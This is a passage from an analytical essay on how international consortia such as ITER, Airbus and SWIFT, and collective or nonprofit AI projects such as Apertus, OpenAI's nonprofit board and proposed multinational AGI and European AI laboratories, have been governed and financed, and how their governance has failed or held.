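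In 2013, ITER's members commissioned an outside assessment of its management, led by William Madia, a former director of an American laboratory. They kept it confidential, but it leaked the following year. It described slow and unclear decisions, too many senior managers, and conflicting priorities between the central organization and the national agencies. Its recommendations included replacing the director-general early, simplifying the bureaucracy and writing a realistic schedule. Bernard Bigot became director-general in 2015, with more authority over technical decisions and a central reserve fund that could pay for changes no single member wanted to finance.

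These reforms did not put the project back on schedule. ITER first planned to start the reactor in 2016, then 2019, then 2025. Under the schedule it announced in 2024, research begins in 2034, and in 2039 the reactor starts using the fuel that should produce large amounts of fusion energy. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion. The usual estimate had risen above €20 billion before the new schedule added about €5 billion more. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member prices its own parts.

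Governance was one of several causes. Nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size before, and the original cost estimate would probably have been too low under any owner. The pandemic also disrupted the factories. But the leaked assessment identified management problems years before the pandemic, and dividing the parts among members added difficulties that a single builder would not have had. ITER is the clearest case of decision paralysis among the five, even though its members could always agree to continue.

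Mutual dependence may also have held ITER together. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia remained a member and kept delivering parts the reactor needed. CERN, where Russia was never a full member, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in 2024. If each member of an AI consortium supplied a different essential input, such as chips, electricity or staff, the others would find it similarly hard to expel one that broke the rules.

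### Airbus

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German aircraft makers that could not compete alone with American companies. A Spanish company joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German partners then held 37.9 percent each, the British 20 percent and the Spanish 4.2 percent. No major decision could be made without both the French and German partners.

Airbus's partners were both its owners and its suppliers. Britain made the wings, Germany much of the fuselage, France the cockpit and Spain parts of the tail. Airbus mainly coordinated the work and sold the aircraft. It bought the parts at negotiated prices, and the partners did not show each other their true costs.

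This created a free-rider problem. If British Aerospace added 10 to the price of a set of wings, Airbus's profit fell by 10. British Aerospace owned a fifth of Airbus, so it lost 2 as an owner and gained 10 as a supplier, for a net gain of 8. The Spanish partner, with its smaller stake, would have kept 9.58 of every 10 it added. Without seeing the full costs, nobody could say with confidence which aircraft made money or which factory was too expensive.

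The Airbus partners agreed in 1997 to form a single company, but they argued for years about what each one's factories were worth. The French state owned the French partner, which made the Germans and the British wary of a merger. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one company, EADS, so only two owners had to agree. Airbus became a single company in 2001, with EADS holding 80 percent and the British partner, by then called BAE Systems, holding the rest. The change came then partly because Airbus needed money and faster decisions, as it was about to spend more than $10 billion on the A380, the largest passenger aircraft ever built.

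The new company owned the factories, so plant managers no longer had an incentive to enrich a separate shareholder by inflating costs. But the change in ownership did not make the engineers work as one team. In 2006 Airbus found that wiring made in Hamburg did not fit A380s being assembled in Toulouse, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of their design software. The A380 was about two years late, and EADS estimated that the delay would reduce its profits by €4.8 billion over several years.

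The partnership built a large and successful business, and the partners gave up their original form because it had become an expensive way to run that business. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, and nearly all of them were models that the partnership had developed. Generous government loans helped it survive long enough to do this. The French, German and Spanish governments together still own about a quarter of the company.

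### SWIFT

In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT to replace telex messages about international payments. An American bank was then promoting its own network, and the founders, like the banks behind Visa, did not want to depend on one that a competitor controlled. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that reallocates shares according to how much members use the network, and votes and board seats largely depend on those shares. More than 11,000 institutions now use SWIFT.

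For decades SWIFT protected its central network and left each bank to protect the computers that connected to it. In February 2016 thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, but not into SWIFT's own network. They used the bank's connection to order payments of almost $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

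The bank's weak security seems to have come mainly from ignorance or complacency rather than free-riding. The bank was guarding its own money and bore most of the loss, so it had good reason to spend more. Free-riding better explains why banks kept quiet about attacks. A year earlier, thieves had taken about $12 million from an Ecuadorian bank in a similar way, and that bank had not told SWIFT. It alone would have borne the embarrassment of a warning that would have helped thousands of other banks.

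SWIFT responded with a compulsory security programme. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones, and required every user to report each year whether it met them. Users could see one another's reports with permission, and SWIFT could tell regulators which banks did not comply. By the end of 2017, 89 percent of users had reported, and they accounted for 99 percent of messages. A year later, 94 percent of users had reported.

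These figures are impressive for a cooperative with members in about 200 countries, but they measure reporting better than security. A user could file a report admitting that it did not meet the controls. Users could also assess themselves until 2021, after which SWIFT required an independent assessment by an internal or external reviewer. Eleven percent of 11,000 users is about 1,200 institutions. They sent very few messages, but Bangladesh Bank was not a heavy user either, and thieves need access through only one institution. Thefts continued, including one of about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the programme.

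A consortium that gave each member a copy of its model would have a worse version of the same weakness, because nobody can reliably recover stolen model weights, whereas the Philippines recovered and returned some of the stolen money. SWIFT also tightened its rules only after a large public loss, despite earlier thefts.

SWIFT has largely avoided deciding for itself whether to cut off members for political reasons. European Union law required it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022, so its members did not have to vote against each other. This was possible only because a government had authority over the cooperative, and a consortium of sovereign states has no such authority above it.

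### What five cases can't prove

| Consortium | Members | Voting | Product | Rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 11 at first, 148 by 2001 | By use, with supermajorities | Satellite links | Few at first, many by the 1990s | Private company since 2001 |
| CERN | 12 at first, 25 by 2025 | One each; near-consensus in practice | Published science | Other physics laboratories | Still owned by states |
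| ITER | 7 | By contribution; often unanimous | Fusion research and know-how | Other fusion projects | Unfinished |
| Airbus | 2 at first, 4 from 1979 | By share; main partners had to agree | Airliners | Boeing | Single company since 2001 |
| SWIFT | 239 at first, over 11,000 users now | Largely by use | Payment messages | Few | Still a cooperative |

The two consortia that became ordinary companies sold something valuable in a competitive market. CERN and ITER have little to sell, and SWIFT has had few serious competitors. This fits Hart and Moore's theory that outside ownership becomes more attractive as competition increases. A frontier model is valuable and has strong competitors, so if this pattern holds, a consortium that owned one would come under pressure to become an ordinary company.

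But five cases cannot establish such a pattern. Even if each of the five features in the table could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and these consortia cover at most five. CERN and ITER, for instance, differ in their voting rules, whether members contribute cash or parts, how far apart the members are, and how hard the machine is to build. Any of these differences could explain why CERN's collider worked while ITER's reactor is so late.

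Founders also choose voting rules to suit the task. Blake and Payton, cited by rosehadshar, studied about 300 international organizations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that small organizations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. If such organizations decide slowly, the cause may be the unanimity rule or the sensitive subject that led states to require it.

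These five consortia are famous because they built something, or at least raised the money to start. Consortia that broke up over the first budget or never agreed on a site are much harder to find. The five cases can show that rival states or firms are able to own advanced technology together for decades, but not how often such attempts succeed.

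## The record of AI projects under collective or nonprofit control

Collective AI projects are much younger than CERN or SWIFT, and few of them have members who vote. Most are research groups or nonprofits that depend on grants and donations. OpenAI is the only organization in the following table that has built frontier models. It did so under a nonprofit's control and reorganized twice to raise the money.

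| Project | Who decides | Who pays | What it built | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Volunteer researchers | France, with computing time | BLOOM, a language model | No successor |
| Apertus | Scientists at Swiss public institutions | The Swiss public | A language model | Little public oversight |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 partner organizations | The EU and the partners | Small test models in 2025 | Work and money spread thinly |
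| Current AI | A nonprofit's leadership | France, foundations and companies | A chatbot that runs on Apertus | Small grants next to its commitments |
| READ-COOP | Its members | Mainly its users | Software that reads old handwriting | None evident by 2024 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit's board | Investors and customers | Frontier models | Staff and investors had more leverage than the board |

### BigScience and a single grant

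BigScience was a year-long research workshop that the AI company Hugging Face began coordinating in 2021. More than a thousand researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. The French state gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, and they used it to train a model called BLOOM. The model, released in July 2022, handled 46 human languages and was about as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It scored below GPT-3 in a broad comparison that Stanford researchers published in late 2022, though most of those tests were in English.

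This is Olson's case of one large contributor who pays for a good that everyone else uses for free. It worked once, but BigScience never trained a successor to BLOOM, and within a year of BLOOM's release companies had released smaller open models that outperformed it. Some participants did go on to train a version of BLOOM that followed instructions better, and Hugging Face started a similar collaboration, BigCode, on models that write software.

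None of the four failures fits the BLOOM workshop very well. Nobody captured or sold it, and its organizers had only planned for it to last a year. It had no arrangement for paying for a second model, which matters because models go out of date so quickly. Anyone can still download BLOOM. Its licence forbids a list of harmful uses, but the workshop has dispersed and is in no position to check what people do with their copies.

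### Apertus

Switzerland has continued to fund its public AI model, Apertus. Researchers at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and at the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the wider research programme received 10 million hours of processor time a year on a public supercomputer. Apertus used 6 million hours in its final training run and perhaps 10 million altogether, which would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour. About 20 researchers spent much of their time on the model for six months, and another 80 or so contributed less.

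The largest version of Apertus scored 69.6 percent on a standard test of knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored over 92 percent. Sanders and Schneier rate Apertus roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Based on similar past comparisons, they estimate that people might still prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time. That estimate is for short conversations, and the gap is probably wider on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

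Apertus has found some uses since then. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* lists a version for in-house translation in Ticino and a set of 16 small models, both from 2026. Version 1.5 accepts images as well as text, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of its size, a much lower standard than matching frontier models. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads in the first year but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

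Download counts are a poor guide to how a model is used. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Apertus team first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton began offering version 1.5 in its assistant. A project that mainly gives its weights away has to ask for the kind of information that commercial developers get from the day they launch.

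The public pays for Apertus but does not govern it. Its scientists kept it separate from Swiss political institutions to avoid extra complexity and to keep control of decisions about their project. They wrote the charter of values that they trained the model to follow, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 percent of it. A survey on a finished text gives residents much less say than a vote would, and the team has said it wants a broader democratic process for later versions. The scientists' position resembles that of managers whom nobody supervises closely, although it is not capture, because they never took control from anyone. This independence has probably helped them work fast so far.

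Although the Apertus project places a high value on independence, it used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score Apertus's answers when training it to follow the charter. Singapore's public model, SEA-LION, came to rely on company models even more. Its developers trained the earliest versions from scratch, but the more recent ones are largely adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba, which do not disclose the models' training data. Sanders and Schneier attribute the change to the trade-off between cost and usefulness. They also report that a coming version of SEA-LION will build on Apertus.

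Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that much of the work of keeping a model in service produces no publications and does not help a researcher win tenure. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the Swiss team. The cooperative could give this work to people whose careers don't depend on publishing.

### Twenty partners in OpenEuroLLM

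OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and aims to build open models for all the official languages of the European Union and several others. Its 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. The three-year budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays about €20.6 million, and doesn't include computing time on Europe's public supercomputers. Divided equally, the budget would give each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for a small team.

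Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted at the launch that such a large consortium could be as focused as a single company. Pleias builds its own models, so she was not neutral, but Hansmann's argument about the cost of disagreement supports her doubt. However, the partners want broadly similar things, and many had worked together before.

In 2025 the project released several dozen models, most of them trained on a single language. Each had about 2 billion parameters (weights), compared with 70 billion in the larger Apertus model. They were research tools for comparing training data, so they are little evidence of whether the consortium can build a large model together. The consortium planned its first full models for mid-2026. The newer European Future AI Initiative has no record yet.

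### Current AI and its 400 million dollars

Current AI is a nonprofit that launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025 to build a public alternative to companies' AI. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025) announced a $400 million investment, with France, Google, Salesforce and several foundations among the core partners. In July 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported commitments of just over $400 million, including €100 million from France. The total had hardly changed in 17 months, although the organization hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

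Current AI's first grants gave four organizations a total of $3.2 million, or 0.8 percent of the money committed. Total spending must be higher, since that figure leaves out salaries and the cost of Current AI's own products, but the nonprofit has yet to turn the pledge into much.

Ten organizations built Current AI's first product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that they assembled it in seven weeks from existing open-source parts, as the start of a 12-month programme. Current AI and its partners run the chatbot, and EPFL is not responsible for it. So people who did not train Apertus control this use of it, rather than the scientists who know it best.

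Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says that its backers are "not investors, they're funders". With no shareholders, nobody can demand a sale. Funders can still influence a nonprofit by threatening to stop paying, and Google, one of the funders, sells models that would compete with a free public one. Nothing suggests that Google has used its funding to influence Current AI, and Current AI's choice of a Swiss public model for its chatbot is weak evidence that it hasn't.

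### Cooperatives with real members

READ-COOP is a cooperative that runs Transkribus, an AI service for reading historical handwriting and print. It grew out of a research project funded by the European Commission. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger, Gooding and six co-authors, 2025) is a study of the cooperative from 2019 to 2024. By October 2024, READ-COOP had 227 members in 30 countries and 235,000 user accounts, and Transkribus had processed 90 million images. Members who answered a questionnaire were highly satisfied with how the cooperative was run.

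There was only about one member for every thousand accounts, which loosely fits Ben-Ner's prediction that successful cooperatives will serve or employ people who have no vote. The fit is loose because many members are probably archives and universities that represent many users, and most people who want an old letter transcribed do not want to help govern a cooperative.

Terras and colleagues admit that READ-COOP's "unique context, community, and success may be an outlier". Public grants had paid for the early research, so the members did not have to. Its users also have a lot in common, which by Hansmann's reasoning makes shared ownership easier. The study is partly a reflection by Terras and colleagues on their own practice, and it has no comparison group. It also predates general-purpose models that read old handwriting well. If users switch to those models, READ-COOP could reach the point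 in Cook's life cycle where members ask what they still need the cooperative for.

The Inference Cooperative is much newer and smaller. Nathan Schneider, a university teacher who has written about cooperatives for years, started it in autumn 2026 to give members access to a range of open models. Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, describes a first charter that gave him all the power but required this to change once there were 50 members, which took about a month. Under the current charter, members can set binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. They have not yet had reason to dismiss him, so it is hard to know whether that right would work in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and he was reinstated within days.

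The cooperative doesn't train models. It only does *inference*, which means running a trained model to answer a user's request. Schneider chose inference because its cost rises with use and it needs little money upfront. By avoiding training, the expensive part of the business, the cooperative avoids most of the financial problems in Cook's list. The project is legally part of a nonprofit called Metagov, which gives it an asset lock.

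### Running a model and training the best one

These projects support the fairly confident conclusion that a cooperative can run AI services for people with similar needs, and that public institutions can train a modest but useful model from scratch. None has come close to the frontier. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, an opinion piece published by the Helmholtz Association, two German researchers write that frontier models are developed in the United States and China.

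Training reverses the economics that attracted Schneider, because nearly all the money is needed before anyone can use the model. If READ-COOP's 227 members had paid the lower estimate of Apertus's computing costs, each would have owed about $159,000. In a cooperative with a million members, each would have owed $36. To match the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, each of those million members would have had to contribute $122,000. That money covers far more than a single training run, but a frontier laboratory needs the rest too.

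Collectives could use the frontier models that companies publish instead of training their own, but only as long as companies keep publishing them. The German researchers point out that a developer decides with each release whether to publish the weights, and they know of no evidence that people can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. A cooperative that runs other people's models can choose among those available, but it has no say over whether a laboratory builds a dangerous model or how it releases one. Having that say was a large part of the case for collective control.

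### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff a share in its success. Returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

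On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public almost no details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

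The directors had the votes they needed but no way to run the laboratory if its staff left, and Microsoft already had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. Like the low-cost brokers in Pirrong's model, OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave. Many had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman or thought the directors incompetent, and nobody can separate these motives now.

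A law firm later reviewed the 2023 episode for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without warning important parties, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board that had prepared and explained its case might have won. The episode is therefore good evidence that a formal right to dismiss managers can fail when staff and funders object, but weaker evidence that it must fail in those circumstances.

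### The recapitalization of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on a simpler structure without profit caps. But a charity's assets must serve its purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, could sue to enforce this. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

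| Owner | Share of the company | Approximate value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Under the conditions the attorneys general obtained, those directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. At the start, though, every director of the company, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's board, so the power to dismiss the company's directors belonged mostly to those directors themselves.

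Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and staff to 100 in total. If the company eventually pays out *R*, the nonprofit would have received *R* − 100 under the caps, or nothing if *R* is below 100. It now receives 0.26*R*. The two are equal when

*R* − 100 = 0.26*R*, so *R* ≈ 135

If OpenAI pays out 110, the nonprofit gets about 29 instead of 10. If it pays out 1,000, the nonprofit gets 260 instead of 900. The real caps varied between investors, and the right to extra shares would give back some of the difference. Still, the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI does moderately well, and it gave up most of its claim to the enormous profits that the caps were designed for.

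The funding round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the new investors bought about 14 percent of it. By itself, that would reduce a 26 percent stake to about 22 percent, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a California jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

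The OpenAI Foundation has also begun making grants. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million for 208 community organizations in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million later. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million in October 2026, for 163 nonprofits. These grants total less than 0.1% of the value of the Foundation's stake at the recapitalization, though it has promised far more. The recipients may use any company's AI or none, and they have no vote at OpenAI.

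### A conversion without members

OpenAI never had members, so it is a poor test of theories about why members sell. Nobody outside the organization voted on the recapitalization, and no saver with £100 in an account stood to receive free shares. The gains from removing the caps went to investors and staff.

In other respects it resembles the building society conversions. The leadership started the process and said it needed capital, and here the need was plainly real. The safeguards were different. Nobody could vote, but two elected officials negotiated the terms on behalf of the public, whereas Britain's regulator had to leave the terms to the members. The officials kept the nonprofit in formal control, while no building society's members kept control after a conversion.

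OpenAI's history is therefore better evidence about the effects of needing capital than about the effects of member voting. It suggests that the cost of staying at the frontier will put heavy pressure on any owner who promises to limit investors' returns. A cooperative in the same position would have needed its members' consent to convert, but the chance of keeping the proceeds would have tempted them to give it.

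## Proposals for collectively governed frontier models, checked against the four failures

Nobody has yet built a frontier model under collective ownership, so we can judge the proposals only by their rules and by how similar rules have worked elsewhere. The most detailed proposal gives one country a majority. The best-funded attempt to start a laboratory, which is in Europe, does not have statutes yet.

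### An AGI project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The organization, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite consortium, would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on their companies. Other countries, including China, could join later.

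The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop its models, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Forethought hopes the project would have a temporary monopoly, which would give it time to slow down at dangerous moments. It also hopes control would be shared enough that no single country controls the result. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

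| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, meaning those that don't race or attack | 10% | Apparently only if they are members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. The United States has 52 of the 100 votes, so it can pass or block any of these decisions alone. On the Banzhaf index, it has all the power and the other members have none, and in this case that result holds however the members vote. Germany would have no more influence over these decisions with 15 percent of the equity than with 1 percent.

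The American share of the votes is also likely to rise above 52 percent. If *u* is the percentage of equity that carries no votes, the share is

52 / (100 − *u*)

If companies buy all of the 23 percent on sale, and those shares carry no votes, the 52 percent stake would hold 52/77, or 67.5 percent, of the votes. That would also meet the two-thirds that the draft treaty requires for major decisions. If the reserved 10 percent carried no votes either, the figure would be about 78 percent.

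The draft's list of major decisions includes choosing the contractor, deploying a model and amending the treaty. It leaves out budgets, appointments and the size of the next training run, so the United States could decide those alone. Some founders might not attend the discussion, because the board seats only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 percent.

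Forethought accepts American control of ordinary decisions because it wants the project to decide quickly and thinks the United States would not join on weaker terms, since the most likely alternative is an AI industry that America dominates anyway. This is a good argument for choosing the proposal over a purely American government project, which would give the other founders no share of the profits and no say over the largest questions. It is less persuasive as an argument for choosing it over several competing companies under regulation. Forethought itself lists concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of replacing them with one central project.

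The smaller founders would pay a lot for their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Nobody pays for the reserved 10 percent of shares, so the investors who buy the other 90 percent must cover the whole cost. If they all paid the same price per share, the United States would owe about $578 billion, the eight other founders $167 billion, and later buyers $256 billion. Each of the eight would pay an average of $21 billion, mostly in return for profits and access to chips.

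The reserved equity pays outsiders not to compete. Suppose the project distributed $1 trillion in profits and 180 countries qualified. Half of the reserved share is split equally, so each country would get about $280 million. The other half is divided by population, so India would get roughly another $9 billion. Countries that raced ahead would lose this money and all AI-related trade with members. These incentives might work on a small country with no prospect of building AGI, but they seem much too weak for a large one that believes it could build AGI first.

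The draft treaty sets no terms for leaving, although the threat to leave may be the smaller founders' best protection. Forethought advises them to form a bloc before they negotiate, and lists threats they could make, such as refusing to sell chip-making machines or closing their markets. But once they sign, they will stop training their own frontier models, and starting again will get harder each year. The Netherlands will have more leverage than most, with or without votes, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

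The timing of the next negotiation also favours the United States. The treaty would be interim, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members won better terms in their second treaty while the United States still needed their cooperation. A country that already hosted half the computing for a working AGI might need much less from its partners, so Forethought adds kill switches and divides the model weights among the founders.

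The project's contractor, like its large members, could capture it. The project would depend on the contractor for nearly everything it knew about its own models, as Intelsat depended on COMSAT. A board of diplomats could find it as hard to replace a company's engineers as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Demutualization looks less likely, since the United States would have little reason to give up a monopoly it controlled, but members could still vote to transfer the technology to a private company.

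### The European Future AI Initiative

According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. It is to be an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for a university. Its founding private partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets.

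| Resource | Announced | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Starting funds | More than €1 billion | Less than 1 percent of OpenAI's March 2026 funding round |
| Private partners' commitment | €800 million over five years | €160 million a year |
| Public computing time | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | About 11,400 chips running continuously |

A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip, so 11,400 chips running for all 8,760 hours of a year would supply about 100 million GPU-hours. With that, EFAI could repeat Apertus's 6-million-hour final training run about 17 times a year on similar chips. This is modest by the standards of large companies. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI started up a single data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 chips.

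Even so, the computing time may be worth more than the money. At the $6 to $10 an hour that Sanders and Schneier used to price Apertus, 100 million hours would cost between $600 million and $1 billion a year. Even at $2 an hour, they would be worth about as much as the private partners' yearly contribution. But the computing is less firmly promised than the money. The Élysée describes the €800 million as a commitment, while the participating countries are only "planning" to provide the computing.

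It is doubtful that EFAI will build a frontier model. Its apparent forerunner had a more ambitious name, the European Frontier AI Initiative. *Frontier AI initiative*, from CFG, a think tank that supported the plan, says that only organizations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, and that the cost is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. If a run cost €1 billion in 2027 and that growth continued, it would cost about €43 billion in 2030. EFAI's starting funds would pay for one run at the 2027 price if it spent them all at once. The launch announcement promises research "beyond large language models", which suggests that the founders don't intend to compete on size. A cheaper training method could make the budget more than sufficient, but EFAI can't count on finding one.

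EFAI does not have voting rules yet. It is planned as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU countries run shared digital projects. When the European Commission created the earlier Digital Commons EDIC, it attached the essential parts of the statutes to its decision. EFAI will have no binding statutes until the Commission approves it in the same way.

Under the 2022 EU decision that introduced EDICs, member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much anyone else contributes, so AMD and Schwarz Digits cannot outvote the governments. But if their €800 million is part of the initial billion or so, they and the other private partners provide most of the money and could still get their way by threatening to stop paying. AMD would also benefit if the laboratory designed its software around AMD chips, and Schwarz Digits has cloud services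 to sell. Airbus's partners had a similar conflict of interest when they were both owners and suppliers.

How the seven governments will decide among themselves is harder to predict. They know each other well. Five are listed as the members of the Digital Commons EDIC in the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), and the other two, Poland and Finland, are observers. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that the EDIC's founders approved its director unanimously. That vote does not show that the rules required unanimity, or that the same countries would agree on where to put a laboratory.

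CFG warned the founders against deciding by consensus, citing earlier European ventures. The early signs are mixed. The forerunner was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026), citing an internal document, reported that its funding, location and leadership were all undecided in February. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

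The Commission lists a "rapid and flexible set-up" among the advantages of EDICs, but other EDICs have taken very different lengths of time to get started.

| EDIC | Starting point | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Commons | Founding decision, October 2025 | Director starts, April 2026 | 5 months |
| Blockchain services | Founding decision, May 2024 | Director starts, October 2025 | 17 months |
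| Digital models of cities | Founding decision, February 2024 | Director appointed, November 2025 | 21 months |
| Genome data | First draft of the application, June 2023 | Founding expected by the end of 2026 | About 3½ years |

The Commission has promised to fast-track EFAI. It needs to, because a 17-month delay that does little harm to a blockchain service could span more than one generation of AI models.

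Openness will make free-riding easy. The other 20 EU countries, and any company in California, will be able to read EFAI's published research without paying for it. EFAI can reward paying members with jobs and computing time, as CERN does with contracts and access. But CFG wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive research in-house and protect it from theft. A laboratory can publish some work and guard the rest, but its members will have to agree on what to publish.

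EFAI also plans a form of partial demutualization. CFG says the initiative aims to hand over the ventures it has nurtured once "private capital can take over", and the launch announcement expresses hope for a new generation of startups. The non-profit would survive, but its most valuable work would move to investors. That wouldn't be a failure if the purpose is to strengthen European industry, but if the purpose is to keep powerful models under public control, the laboratory would give up that control whenever it succeeded. Keeping shares in each new company would return some of the profit to the members but wouldn't necessarily give them a say over the model.

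### CERN for AI

People have used the label "CERN for AI" for several different plans. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) reviews some of the European ones, including a "CERN for AI in Science" that the Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024 and a long-standing "AI moonshot" from a confederation of European AI laboratories. The plans share the idea that governments would pool money and computing in a research institution that none of them could afford alone.

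Advocates tend to use CERN as a model selectively. CFG cites it as a precedent for mixing researchers of many nationalities, so that funding goes to the best project rather than the best-connected country. The same paper recommends moving away from consensus, although CERN's members in practice seek near-unanimity before making large commitments. A laboratory that had to keep its model secret also could not adopt CERN's openness.

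RAISE, the European plan with the most modest institution, has advanced furthest. Launched by the Commission in November 2025, it is a "virtual institute" that pools resources for AI in science without a central laboratory, so countries don't need to fight over a site. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) describes it as still in a pilot phase that August. Its money comes from EU research programmes. This also limits free-riding, because governments have already paid into the EU budget and can't withhold a share from this project alone. In October, The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported pledges of support from Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others. RAISE helps scientists use and study AI, but it would not give governments control of a frontier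 model, and part of its support comes from companies that own such models.

### Airbus for AI and the middle powers

An "Airbus for AI" would be a business in which companies from several countries, with government backing, combined to sell a product that none could develop alone. Customers would supply much of the money, so the project would depend less on annual budgets than a CERN would. But it would have to win customers from companies that were already ahead, and its partners would have the same conflict of interest as Airbus's, because they would both own the joint company and supply it. If it succeeded, the partners would have good reason to merge into an ordinary company, as Airbus's did. That would suit a country that wanted an independent supplier, but not one that wanted a say in how the model was used.

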